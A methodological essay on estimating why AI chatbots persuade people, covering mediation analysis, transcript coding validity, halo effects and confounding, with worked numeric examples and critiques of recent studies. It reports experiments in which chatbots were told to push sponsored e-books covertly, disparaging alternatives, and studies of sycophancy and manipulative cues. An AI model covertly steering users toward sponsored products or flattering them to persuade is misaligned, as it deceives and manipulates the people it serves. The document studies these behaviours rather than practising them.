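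Trust needs two questions, because people can doubt an AI's judgement without suspecting its motives. Some users did this with DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand built for a 2024 experiment in which it tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on the three researchers' own qualitative rereading of the published transcripts, which looked at how participants resisted. Some treated the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, meaning that people attribute unflattering human qualities to a machine and dismiss its arguments because of them.

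They argue that standard before-and-after attitude measures also miss what users believe about the system's knowledge and whose interests it serves, their informal theories of how AI works, and their ability to judge where a machine's claims come from. A user who thinks the AI consults all available knowledge may defer to it, while one who thinks its developers have biased it may reject the same message before considering the argument. Researchers who ignore these beliefs may attribute persuasion to the quality of the arguments when it depended on how users saw the source.

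The quotations show that this kind of resistance exists, but not how common it is or how much persuasion it prevented. A prior belief that chatbots are biased can lower both trust and attitude change, so it can bias an estimate of the effect through trust even though random assignment keeps it from biasing the estimate of the total effect. Researchers should therefore ask about such beliefs before the conversation, which could change them, and adjust for the answers.

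### Coding transcripts with a language model

Tens of thousands of conversations are too many to read closely, so researchers usually have a language model label the transcripts using written definitions. To validate the labels, people label a sample by hand. The researchers refine the model's instructions on one part of the sample and measure how well its labels agree with the human labels on the rest.

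Language models can count the claims in a message fairly well. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the fact-checkable claims from each AI message, and a version with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their average count correlated with the model's count at r = 0.87, and their accuracy ratings correlated with the model's ratings at r = 0.84.

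These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy a little. The researchers chose messages spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims, although messages in the full data averaged only 0.7, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. GPT-4o also wrote all 198 messages, so the test does not show how well it counts claims in other models' prose. A correlation also cannot reveal consistent overcounting or undercounting, since it would be 1 even if the model always counted twice as many claims as the fact-checkers.

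Manipulative cues are much harder to code. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge, a language model prompted with examples, on 499 model turns from 271 conversations. Crowd-workers supplied 5,401 annotations, and experts and the research team added more. On clear examples labelled by two to five outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. They then assembled a challenge set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. On this set, the judge matched human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people confirmed 69.9% of the cues it reported.

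Domain experts also labelled a small part of the challenge set. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's version of the cues is more stable than laypeople's, if conservative. They may be right, but 0.15 is very low, which suggests that the borderline cases may have no agreed answer for a judge to learn. Such disagreement is unsurprising given the definitions. An appeal to fear, for instance, involves exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, so a coder must know how serious the danger really is.

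High percentage agreement can also be uninformative when nearly every transcript gets the same code. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 experiment with spoken conversations, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to code 452 transcripts and checked its coding on 19 of them. Gemini agreed with the lead researcher on 92.1% of codes, averaged across categories, and with a second member of the team on 90.1%. For "validation", meaning enthusiastic praise of the user's insight, agreement with the lead researcher was 94.7%. But the lead researcher had found validation in 18 of the 19 transcripts and Gemini had found it in all 19, so a program that always answered "yes" would have matched the researcher equally well.

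Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance from how often each coder says "yes",

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p and c are both 18/19, so κ is 0. The sample contained almost no conversations without praise, so this doesn't prove the judge is bad at recognizing it. For sycophancy, κ was 0.64 with the first coder and 0 with the second, who marked every transcript as sycophantic. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report a version of κ less sensitive to lopsided categories. A better test would include more of the rare cases and replace yes-or-no codes with counts, such as the number of compliments per message. Counts also suit mediation analysis better, because the mere presence of a feature found in nearly every conversation cannot explain why some persuaded more than others.

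Three further precautions are worth taking:

- Hand-code a random sample of real conversations as well as the difficult cases, because only a random sample shows how often the judge errs in ordinary use.
- Check the error rate separately in each condition. A judge that overcounts praise only in persuasive conversations creates a false difference in rapport.
- Hide the listener's replies from the judge where the code allows it, since a reply such as "you've convinced me" may influence how the judge rates the argument before it.

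Even errors that are purely random matter, because they usually make a route look weaker than it is.

### Separating content from handling in the voice study

Frantzi and colleagues tried to separate what the AI argued from how it managed the interaction. They asked 616 UK participants to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or "gone too far". Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions, or no position, but didn't tell it to persuade. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

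The coding scheme covers six techniques: validation, new evidence, leading questions, hedging, changing the subject, and reframing the user's point. For each one, the judge recorded whether it appeared and whether it mainly strengthened or weakened the user's claim. It also recorded whether the AI addressed the user's stated reasons and whether the conversation as a whole was sycophantic.

The AI that argued "not far enough" moved opinion by 0.96 points in its direction, and the one that argued "too far" by 0.38. The "not far enough" AI introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the user's reasons in 85%, compared with 88% and 52% for the "too far" AI. The "too far" AI also hedged and changed the subject more often, and when users disagreed with it, it addressed their reasons only 24.5% of the time. Yet users rated the two equally persuasive, so a questionnaire alone would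 have missed the difference in how far they moved opinion.

Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (−0.05 points, standard error 0.25), but it was associated with higher ratings for alignment with the user's beliefs, pleasant feelings and persuasiveness. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy affects how people experience a conversation but not how it changes their opinions. The data are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations counted as non-sycophantic, and the margin of error includes associations as large as the full effect of the "too far" AI. The main analysis also uses opinion ratings on which higher means "too far". If the sycophancy analysis does the same, any persuasive benefit would raise ratings in one condition and lower them in the other, and these changes would partly cancel out.

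The measures of sycophancy and argument also overlap. The judge is instructed to rate a conversation as more sycophantic if the AI drops its challenges when the user resists. An AI that does this is accommodating the user, but it is also making fewer arguments. To keep rapport separate from arguments, a measure of rapport should count only wording, such as praise and sympathy, and not whether the AI pressed its case.

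### The halo problem

The ratings in the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues probably show a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific rating. The questionnaire had 14 items, two for each of the seven persuasion mechanisms, and the AI outscored the professional canvassers on every item. The researchers suggest this may be partly because participants felt convinced.

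The AI's leads on individual mechanisms add to the suspicion. It had instructions to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and it led on that mechanism by 10.3 points. But it led by 15.0 points on helping people form concrete plans to act and by 12.6 on building up their commitment step by step, though it was assigned neither strategy. It may have used them anyway, and coding the transcripts would help show whether it did.

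An invented example shows why this matters for mediation. Suppose everyone feels the same warmth towards the AI, 60 out of 100, after either a persuasive or a neutral conversation. Good arguments in the persuasive conversation convince half the people who hear them, and those people then rate the AI 10 points higher on every question. Average reported warmth is then 65 after the persuasive conversation and 60 after the neutral one, and the people who report more warmth are the ones who changed their minds. The data look the same as they would if rapport had changed their minds.

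Halo effects don't fully explain how participants rated the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write short, slow messages, participants rated its arguments 11.8 points weaker but rated it 7.5 points more human-like. A general impression of the AI would have moved both ratings in the same direction. Participants also felt 6.8 points less understood, which could be a halo effect or a real consequence of getting shorter replies.

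The question about ease of reading helps detect halo effects. If the messages have the same length and style in both conditions, being convinced should not make them easier to read, so a difference in this rating suggests that a general impression may be affecting the other ratings too. Without that control, the difference is ambiguous. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, where the AI was least persuasive, participants rated it lower on every favourable quality, including ease of understanding. This could be a halo effect, or the conversations may have been worse. Asking about specific events also helps, because a general impression is less likely to affect answers to "Did the AI mention a cost you had not considered?" than to "Was the AI informative?"

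### Before or after the attitude question

In the voice study, the DeepMind study and the 2025 experiments, participants reported their final attitude before rating the AI. Questions about trust or warmth therefore could not influence the attitude and bias the estimate of the total effect. However, this order means that researchers measure the supposed cause after its effect. A participant who has just moved her attitude rating from 40 to 60 may call the arguments strong to justify the change.

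Asking participants about the AI before measuring their attitudes follows the assumed causal order but may change the attitudes they report. A question about the AI's motives can make people suspicious and lead them to discount what they heard. An active control group that answers the same questions does not fully solve this, because suspicion matters more after a persuasive conversation than after small talk. This order also does not remove the halo effect. Someone convinced by the third message has already changed their mind before the questionnaire, and their new opinion can influence how they rate the AI.

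Randomizing whether people first state their attitude or rate the AI shows how large these problems are. Comparing final attitudes between the two orders shows whether rating the AI changed people's attitudes, and comparing the ratings shows whether stating an attitude changed how people rated the AI. This design needs a large sample. With 500 people in each combination of conversation and order, and a standard deviation of 20 points in final attitudes, the difference in persuasive effect between the two orders has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A smaller study would do better to ask for the attitude first and measure the arguments from transcripts, since transcript measures do not depend on question order.

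### Control groups that had no conversation

The natural indirect effect of rapport depends on M(0), the rapport a participant would feel in the control condition. If that condition has no conversation, the participant has nobody to feel rapport with. Frantzi and colleagues therefore did not ask their 164 control participants the questions about the conversation. The flip cards in the DeepMind study raise the same problem.

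Any rapport score assigned to a control group that had no conversation partner is arbitrary. In the equations used earlier, attitudes after the persuasive conversation are 54 at the rapport people actually feel, which is 5 out of 10, and 44 at a rapport of 0. Entering 0 for the control group therefore gives an indirect effect of 10 points, while entering 5, the midpoint of the scale, gives an effect of 0. Controlled direct effects have the same problem, because rapport can't be fixed at 3 for someone with no conversation partner. Leaving out the control group avoids inventing a value, but then the analyst can show only that people who felt more rapport changed their minds more, which could be a halo effect.

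If the control group chats with the AI about a neutral topic, researchers can measure rapport, enjoyment and trust in the AI in both groups. The indirect effect through rapport then covers only the rapport that the persuasive conversation adds to what a neutral chat produces. Control participants still can't rate the strength of the AI's arguments for the policy, because their chat contained none. Researchers can instead ask all participants how strong the reasons for the policy are.

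A neutral conversation about the same policy would make both questions meaningful, but it is hard to keep a conversation neutral. In the voice study, the AI with no assigned position still moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Comparison with such a control group would understate the effect of an AI that argued for that side and overstate the effect of one that argued against it.

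## Estimating indirect effects when only the conversation is randomized

Suppose an experiment finds a total effect of 11 points and measures rapport for every participant in both groups. To estimate how much of that effect came through rapport, most researchers use a regression method that social psychologists have relied on since the 1980s. The result can be interpreted causally only under an assumption that randomizing the conversation does not guarantee.

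### The product method

Baron and Kenny popularized the method in a 1986 paper on moderators and mediators. It uses two regressions. A regression estimates how much an outcome differs, on average, between people who differ by one unit on one variable and are alike on the other variables in the equation. In the notation used earlier, the two equations are:

M = i₁ + aT + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + e₂

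Here i₁ and i₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything the equations leave out. The coefficient a is the extra rapport people feel after the persuasive conversation. The coefficient b is the difference in attitude that goes with one more point of rapport among people who had the same type of conversation. The product ab is the estimated indirect effect, and c′ is the estimated direct effect. If a is 2 and b is 1.5, the indirect effect is 3 points, and the remaining 8 of the 11 points are the direct effect.

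Researchers usually get a confidence interval for ab by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their participants, allowing repeats, and recalculate ab. They repeat this thousands of times, and the 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

The equations above assume that a one-point increase in rapport changes attitude by the same amount after either conversation. In the earlier example, it raised attitude by 1 point after the neutral conversation and 2 after the persuasive one. If the groups are equal in size and rapport varies equally within each, the regression averages these two values, so b is 1.5. The estimated indirect effect is then 3, whereas the natural indirect effect was 4 in the persuasive condition and 2 in the neutral condition. Adding the interaction term TM to the second regression recovers both natural indirect effects.

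### Filling in the rating that nobody gives

Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, set out a procedure that works with almost any pair of models. It estimates Y(1, M(0)), the attitude a person would have after the persuasive conversation if rapport were what the neutral conversation would have produced.

1. Fit one model that predicts rapport from the conversation and the participant's background, and another that predicts attitude from the conversation, rapport, their interaction and the same background.
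2. Use the rapport model to simulate each participant's rapport after each conversation, with realistic random variation. One participant might get 5.3 after the persuasive conversation and 2.6 after the neutral one.
3. Use the attitude model to predict her attitude after the persuasive conversation at both levels of rapport. The earlier equations give 54.6 and 49.2, a difference of 5.4.
4. Repeat this many times for every participant and average the differences. In the example, the average would be close to 4.
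5. Bootstrap the whole procedure to get a confidence interval.

The procedure is especially useful for yes-or-no outcomes, such as signing a petition, because the simulation gives probabilities. Researchers often analyse these outcomes with logistic regression, whose coefficients are not in percentage points, so multiplying two of them gives a number that is hard to interpret.

With only two levels of rapport, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. These invented figures reproduce the effects in the earlier example:

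| | Share with high rapport | Average attitude if rapport is low | Average attitude if rapport is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | 20% | 42 | 47 |
| Persuasive conversation | 60% | 48 | 58 |

The average attitude is 43 after the neutral conversation and 54 after the persuasive one. To estimate Y(1, M(0)), the analyst combines the attitudes from the persuasive row with the rapport shares from the neutral row: 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 58 = 50. The indirect effect is therefore 54 − 50 = 4, and the direct effect is 50 − 43 = 7. With X for the background variables, the general formula is

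E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | T = 1, M = m, X = x] × P(M = m | T = 0, X = x) × P(X = x)

The 48 in this calculation comes from people who had the persuasive conversation and did not warm to the AI. The method uses their views to estimate what people who did warm to it would have thought if they had felt less rapport. This estimate is unreliable if people who don't warm to a friendly persuader are also harder to convince for other reasons.

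Weighting gives the same average rating of 50 without a model of attitudes. In the persuasive group, 40% of participants have low rapport, compared with 80% in the neutral group. The analyst gives each low-rapport participant in the persuasive group a weight of 2 and each high-rapport participant a weight of 1/3. The persuasive group then has the neutral group's mix of rapport, and its average rating is 50. This avoids errors from a wrong attitude model, such as one that assumes rapport has a linear effect when its benefit levels off. But weighting requires a good model of how rapport depends on the conversation and on participants' backgrounds. If hardly anyone in the persuasive group has low rapport, a few people get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

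Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by starting from the attitude model's predictions and correcting them with the weighted prediction errors. In an experiment with known assignment probabilities, they give the right answer in large samples if either the attitude model or the rapport model is correct. This protects only against errors in the form of the models. If a common cause of rapport and attitude is missing from the data, all of these methods can give the same wrong answer.

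### What sequential ignorability requires

The assumption behind all these estimates is sequential ignorability. Imai and colleagues write it as two conditions, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the vertical bar means "among people with":

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

Both must hold for every background x, every level of rapport m and every pair of conversations t and t′.

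In persuasion terms, the first condition is that the type of conversation a participant has is unrelated to the rapport she would feel in either type and the attitude she would report. Random assignment guarantees this. The condition could fail if participants chose their own chatbot, because people open to persuasion might choose the persuasive one.

The second condition is that rapport is as good as random among people with the same background who had the same type of conversation. Within such a group, people who felt a rapport of 7 and people who felt a rapport of 3 would have to report the same attitudes, on average, if they had all felt the same level of rapport, whatever that level was. Randomizing the conversation does not ensure this, because each participant's temperament, mood and replies also affect rapport. If agreeableness raises both rapport and persuasion, the regression's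 estimate of the effect of rapport will include some of the effect of agreeableness. Because t and t′ can differ, the second condition also includes the cross-world assumption described earlier.

Because the conversation is randomized, we can interpret *a*, its estimated effect on the mediator, as causal. But *b*, the coefficient relating the mediator to the outcome, is still only a correlation. The indirect effect is the product of *a* and *b*, so its estimate is no more reliable than the estimate of *b*.

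Adjusting for more variables helps only if the conversation could not have changed them. Engagement during the conversation, for instance, does not belong in X. Each level of the mediator must also be possible in both conditions for every kind of participant. If every persuasive conversation contains at least ten factual claims and no neutral one contains any, the experiment provides no data on how the persuasive conversation would work without claims. Statistical software will still produce an estimate by extrapolating beyond the data.

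### What to ask before the conversation

The second condition becomes more plausible when researchers have measured the likely common causes of the mediator and the attitude. Five are worth asking about in almost any persuasion experiment:

| Variable | How it could influence both the mediator and the final attitude | A possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Prior attitude | People who already lean towards the AI's side may find it more trustworthy and will probably end up closer to its position | How much do you support this policy? (0–100) |
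| Attitude certainty | People who are sure of their view may dismiss both the AI and its case | How sure are you of your answer? (0–100) |
| Knowledge | Well-informed people learn less from the AI and may have counterarguments ready | A short factual quiz on the policy |
| Trust in AI | People who trust chatbots in general may trust this one more and check its claims less | How far do you trust answers from AI systems? (1–7) |
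| Agreeableness | Agreeable people may rate any partner warmly and concede more readily | A short personality questionnaire |

Prior attitude is the most valuable of these because it usually predicts the final attitude far better than anything else. Agreeableness is one of the most likely sources of bias in an estimate of the effect through rapport, but it is easy to leave out because it contributes little to estimating the total effect.

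When the mediator is a feature of the AI's messages, researchers also need to adjust for differences between users that shape those messages. A chatbot adapts to the user, so a stubborn or eloquent user gets different messages than a receptive one does. To record these differences before the AI can affect them, researchers can ask everyone to write down the reasons for their view before software assigns the conversation. They can then code the text for confidence, length and quality of reasoning and adjust for those codes.

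Five or six questions will not capture everything that makes a person both warm and persuadable, and each measures its trait with some error. Adjusting for the answers therefore reduces confounding by an unknown amount.

### Learning, trust and enjoyment

Several recent experiments used regressions of this kind to study why AI persuades. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point opinion scale. In the first experiment, on aid to Ukraine (N = 811), the persuasive chatbot moved participants 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than a control chatbot did. The second, on immigration (N = 838), compared the chatbot with a written list of arguments and with human persuaders who could earn a $1 bonus. The three did not differ significantly in how far they moved people, although participants enjoyed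 the chatbot most.

To explain this, Walter regressed movement towards the midpoint on five ratings from the second experiment, adjusting for the participant's starting distance from the midpoint and for the format. Rescaled to a 10-point difference in each rating, the results were:

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Extra movement towards the midpoint | p |
|---|---|---|
| Learned new information | 0.027 | 0.006 |
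| Saw familiar information differently | 0.056 | < 0.001 |
| Trust | 0.051 | < 0.001 |
| Enjoyment | 0.009 | 0.45 |
| Felt that individual concerns were addressed | −0.020 | 0.056 |

Learning was also associated with more persuasion among people who reported more trust. The abstract concludes that learning and trust drive persuasion but enjoyment does not. Walter later describes the evidence more accurately, warning that the analysis is correlational because participants gave the ratings after the conversation.

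The coefficients in the table correspond to b in the product method, and Walter did not multiply them by the a coefficients to get indirect effects. This matters for trust because, in the first experiment, participants trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the control chatbot, which had instructions to make them feel validated in their opinions. If trust does make people easier to persuade, the indirect effect through trust in that experiment was negative, and the chatbot persuaded people despite this. Trust can predict who changed their mind within a condition without explaining why the persuasive conversation worked better than the control.

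The evidence against an effect of enjoyment is also weak. The 95% confidence interval for the enjoyment coefficient runs from about −0.014 to 0.032 per 10 points, which includes the estimate for learning, so the data do not show that enjoyment matters less than learning.

Even the direction of the result for learning is in doubt. Another regression in the same paper, with final distance from the midpoint as the outcome, links more learning to a final opinion *further* from the midpoint. The two results contradict each other because both regressions adjust for starting distance, and their coefficients are almost identical in size. A coding error could explain the contradiction. In the first experiment, Walter asked participants how much of the information they already knew, so the answers would have to be reversed to measure learning. If the second experiment used the same question, one of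 the two regressions may have used unreversed answers.

Walter also had GPT-4o count the arguments in each conversation. Each additional argument in a chatbot conversation was associated with 0.10 points less movement, which Walter attributes partly to over-arguing. The same pattern could arise if the chatbot gave more arguments to people who were harder to persuade, as it may have done. In the first experiment, the chatbot was instructed to stop only when it knew the participant was convinced, and Walter writes that the AI worked the same way in the second.

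In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a different result on trust with a different treatment. They randomly assigned 274 people to a video on the history of AI or to LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model during its training. Everyone then talked with an AI that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a good cause or recommended a hotel. No real money changed hands. The tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%).

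Neither self-rated AI literacy nor trust in AI mediated the reduction. The tutorial raised literacy (standardized a = 0.27), but literacy did not predict who gave in (b = −0.04). Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups (a = −0.01) and did not predict the outcome either (b = 0.04). Fan and colleagues conclude that the tutorial worked in some way that these two scales do not measure.

Random assignment supports the trust result better than the literacy result. If the tutorial changed trust no more than the video did, a shift in average trust cannot explain the tutorial's benefit, whatever the value of b. The literacy result depends on b, and confounding could hide a real effect. For example, people who rate their own AI skills highly may be overconfident in general and easier to persuade. Participants reported trust and literacy before the persuasion began, so being persuaded could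 not have changed their answers. But the sample is too small to rule out modest indirect effects. The analysis also concerns how a tutorial protects people, so trust may still play a part in how an AI conversation persuades them.

### Emphatic words and sales tactics

Transcript measures avoid the problem that persuaded people give the AI flattering ratings. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired about 700 quiz takers with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each of ten questions, the persuader argued for a randomly chosen answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human.

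The researchers tested five features of the persuaders' text as mediators of this advantage: total words, positive or negative tone, hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally". With all five in one model, the results for the two most important features were:

| Part of Claude's advantage | Estimate in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
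|---|---|---|
| Through maximizers | 1.41 | 0.72 to 2.69 |
| Through total words | 4.84 | −1.42 to 10.89 |
| Through all five features | 6.20 | −0.20 to 12.43 |

The direct effect was 1.73 points and the total effect was 7.93. Liu and colleagues emphasize maximizers, the only feature with a statistically significant indirect effect, and suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from its extremely confident claims. But maximizers account for only 18% of the advantage. The estimated indirect effect of length is more than three times as large, though far less certain. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so probably few Claude conversations were as short as a typical human one, and the statistical model had to extrapolate.

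The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They note that counting words ignores how the persuader used them, and that maximizers may be a proxy for other, unmeasured features of the text. Another possible confounder is the share of right answers each persuader had to defend, which varied by chance. Quiz takers followed Claude 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. If persuaders write "definitely" more often when they are right, quiz takers who see the word more often will also comply more often, even if the word itself has no effect. The share of right answers is recorded for every quiz taker, so researchers can adjust for it.

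A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 also found an indirect effect through maximizers, of 1.61 points. The indirect effect through all five features was 3.24 points, but a direct effect of −4.58 points more than offset it, leaving DeepSeek with no overall advantage. An analyst who looked for mediators only after finding a total effect, as Baron and Kenny recommended, would have missed both the indirect and direct effects. However, the follow-up took its human persuaders from the first study instead of randomly assigning quiz takers to DeepSeek or a human, so differences between the two samples could affect every estimate, even the a path.

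*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applied the product method to eleven mediators at once. Participants chose an e-book with a chatbot's help, and software had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 40.7% when it was also told to hide what it was doing. The mediation analysis covered 1,207 people across these two conditions and a third in which participants saw a "Sponsored" label.

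Three language models coded each book description for eleven sales tactics. For each conversation and tactic, the researchers calculated how much more often the chatbot used the tactic in favour of sponsored books than of the others. They then fitted

Y = α + Σ βₖΔₖ + condition + model + condition × model + ε

where Y is 1 if the participant chose a sponsored book, Δₖ is the imbalance in tactic k, and "model" is the language model behind the chatbot. The indirect effect is the sum of the eleven products aₖβₖ, where aₖ is the change in the imbalance between two conditions.

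The strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books (β = 20.9 points), flat descriptions of the other books (18.9) and linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes (11.8). A large β does not guarantee a large indirect effect. Instructions to be subtle reduced the imbalance in flat descriptions from 42 to 8 percentage points, but reduced the imbalance in caveats only from 55 to 38. Multiplying these changes by the coefficients gives roughly 6.4 points for flat descriptions and 3.6 for caveats. All eleven tactics together account for 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 17.6) of the 20.5-point difference between the open and subtle conditions.

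Salvi and colleagues state that only the a coefficients are causal. They describe the β coefficients as partial associations because the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each reader. They are less careful in their discussion, where they write that mediation analysis "reveals" that the models' persuasive power rests more on disparaging the alternatives than on praising sponsored books. For some readers, a sponsored book would be the best match for their request by chance. The chatbot would then have honest reasons to be lukewarm about the other books, and the reader would have good reason to choose the sponsored one. Measuring how well each book fitted the request would help separate this from persuasion. The researchers also asked about trust in AI before the task, but did not include it in the mediation equation.

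Adding linguistic features such as word count to the eleven tactics reduced the unexplained gap to less than 2 points. The researchers conclude that the measured features account for over 90% of the difference, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 163%. The analysis leaves out the condition in which the chatbot listed sponsored books first but did not promote them, where 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book. It therefore addresses why subtle promotion sold fewer sponsored books than open promotion, but not why promotion worked.

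## How these estimates go wrong, and how to test them

Most studies of why AI persuades, including the one by Salvi and colleagues, estimate b, the link between the mediator and the attitude, from a correlation. Invented populations show how large the resulting errors can be, because their true effects are fixed in advance.

### Hidden temperament

Suppose people differ in a trait U, such as agreeableness, that raises both their rapport with an AI and the amount their attitude changes. If M is rapport and Y is attitude change,

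M = 2T + U + e

Y = 8T + 3U + f

Here e and f are random, and the variances of U, e and f are 1, 1 and 16. M does not appear in the second equation, so rapport does not affect attitudes and the true indirect effect is 0.

The product method instead estimates an indirect effect of 3 of the 8 points. Among people who had the same type of conversation, the covariance of rapport and attitude change is 3, all of it due to U, and the variance of rapport is 2. The regression coefficient b is therefore 3/2 = 1.5, and multiplying it by a = 2 gives 3. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the bias.

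Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why random assignment does not prevent this. Controlling for rapport means comparing people who feel the same rapport after different conversations. In the example, two people might both have a rapport score of 2. If one had the persuasive conversation, it gave her those 2 points, so her temperament is probably average. If the other had the neutral conversation, it added nothing to her score, and on average half of that score comes from being unusually agreeable (U = 1). That trait adds 3 points to her attitude change, so the persuasive conversation seems to have a direct effect of only 8 − 3 = 5 points, and the regression attributes the other 3 to rapport. In Simonsohn's simulation, a mediator that has no effect on the outcome appears to account for 100% of the treatment's effect.

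One warning sign is an estimate that keeps falling as the analyst adds background questions to the regression. Another is a mediator that predicts attitude change even in the neutral group, where the AI didn't argue for the policy. In the example, b is 1.5 in that group too. Finding no such relationship in the neutral group is only mildly reassuring, because some traits may affect attitude change only when someone is trying to persuade.

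The remedy is to measure the trait before the conversation, but a rough measure removes only part of the bias. Adjusting for U itself would lower the estimate from 3 to 0, while adjusting for a questionnaire score in which half the variation is noise would lower it only to 2.

### Noisy measures

Now suppose that trust does account for 6 of the 10 points in total. The conversation raises trust by 2 points, and each point of trust raises attitude by 3 points. The researchers measure trust with one question that has a reliability of 60%, meaning that within each condition only 60% of the variation in the answers reflects real differences in trust.

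Random noise in the trust answers does not bias a, because it averages out when researchers compare whole groups. But two people whose answers differ by one point differ by only 0.6 points in actual trust, on average, so the estimate of b shrinks from 3 to 1.8. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 3.6 points instead of 6, and the other 2.4 points are wrongly counted as part of the direct effect.

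With two mediators, noise in measuring one also causes part of its effect to be attributed to the other. Suppose the conversation raises perceived argument strength and trust by one standard deviation each, and each increase adds 3 points to the persuasive effect. People who find the case strong also tend to trust the AI, with a correlation of 0.5 within conditions. If the researchers measure argument strength perfectly and trust with a reliability of 0.6, the regression attributes 3.7 points to arguments and 1.6 to trust. This happens because the trust measure doesn't capture all the real differences in trust. Argument strength predicts some of the missed differences, so the regression counts their effect as an effect of arguments.

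Researchers can count claims in a transcript fairly accurately but often measure trust with a single question. This difference in measurement biases the comparison between arguments and trust in favour of arguments.

When a measure is noisy, questions meant to measure the same thing agree only weakly within each condition. Reliability calculated from the whole sample can hide this noise. If actual trust has a standard deviation of 1 within each condition, a within-condition reliability of 0.6 rises to 0.75 when the analyst pools the two groups, because the 2-point gap between them counts as real variation.

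Asking several questions about trust reduces the noise. With one mediator, the analyst can also divide the estimate by the measure's reliability, which here gives 3.6 / 0.6 = 6. Both remedies assume that the errors are random. A halo effect makes the answers agree, so the measure looks reliable while b may be much too large. Researchers therefore can't assume that imperfect measurement makes their estimates conservative.

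### Trust that comes from being convinced

Being convinced can create trust, and the regression will then credit trust with the persuasion that produced it. Suppose the conversation changes attitudes by 8 points without any help from trust, and people then trust the AI more the further they have moved:

Y = 8T + f

M = 0.2Y + e

If the variance of f is 25 and the variance of e is 1, the conversation raises trust by 1.6 points and the regression estimate of b is 2.5. The estimated indirect effect is then 4 points, half of the total, even though trust had no effect on anyone's opinion.

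The mistake can't be detected from these data, because a model in which trust changes attitudes fits the averages, variances and correlations as well as one in which attitudes change trust. The solution has to come from the timing of the measurements. Fan and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about trust before the persuasion began, but that works only for a treatment that comes earlier still, such as their tutorial. For trust that arises during the conversation, researchers can instead use message features, which a questionnaire answer cannot alter, or experiments that change trust directly.

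### Engagement as a confounder and as a filter

Some common causes of the mediator and the attitude are themselves effects of the conversation. Suppose the persuasive conversation raises engagement by 2 points, each point of engagement raises rapport by 1 point and attitude by 3, and rapport has no effect on attitude. The conversation also raises attitude by 4 points in other ways, so its total effect is 10 points. If engagement and rapport each have their own random variation with a variance of 1, a regression that omits engagement wrongly attributes 3 of those 10 points to rapport.

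Adding engagement to the attitude regression corrects b to 0, but the coefficient for the conversation becomes 4 because holding engagement constant removes the 6 points that passed through it. An analyst who reports 4 as the effect of everything except rapport understates that effect by 6 points.

*Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar case in an experiment on immigration news by Brader, Valentino and Suhay. A threatening story may raise anxiety directly, but it may also convince readers that immigration is costly, and that belief may both make them anxious and turn them against immigration. Estimating the natural effect through anxiety then requires a strong extra assumption, such as no interaction between the story and anxiety. Without it, researchers can estimate only a joint or interventional effect.

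Analysts sometimes filter on engagement by dropping participants who left early or failed an attention check. This can make a conversation appear persuasive when it changed nobody's mind. Suppose participants are randomly assigned to a neutral conversation or one meant to persuade, and neither has any effect on their views. In each group, half are open-minded and would rate the policy at 60, and half are stubborn and would rate it at 40. Everyone finishes the neutral conversation, but the stubborn half leave the persuasive one early. The difference in average ratings is 50 − 50 = 0 if the analysis includes everyone, but 60 − 50 = 10 if it includes only those who finished.

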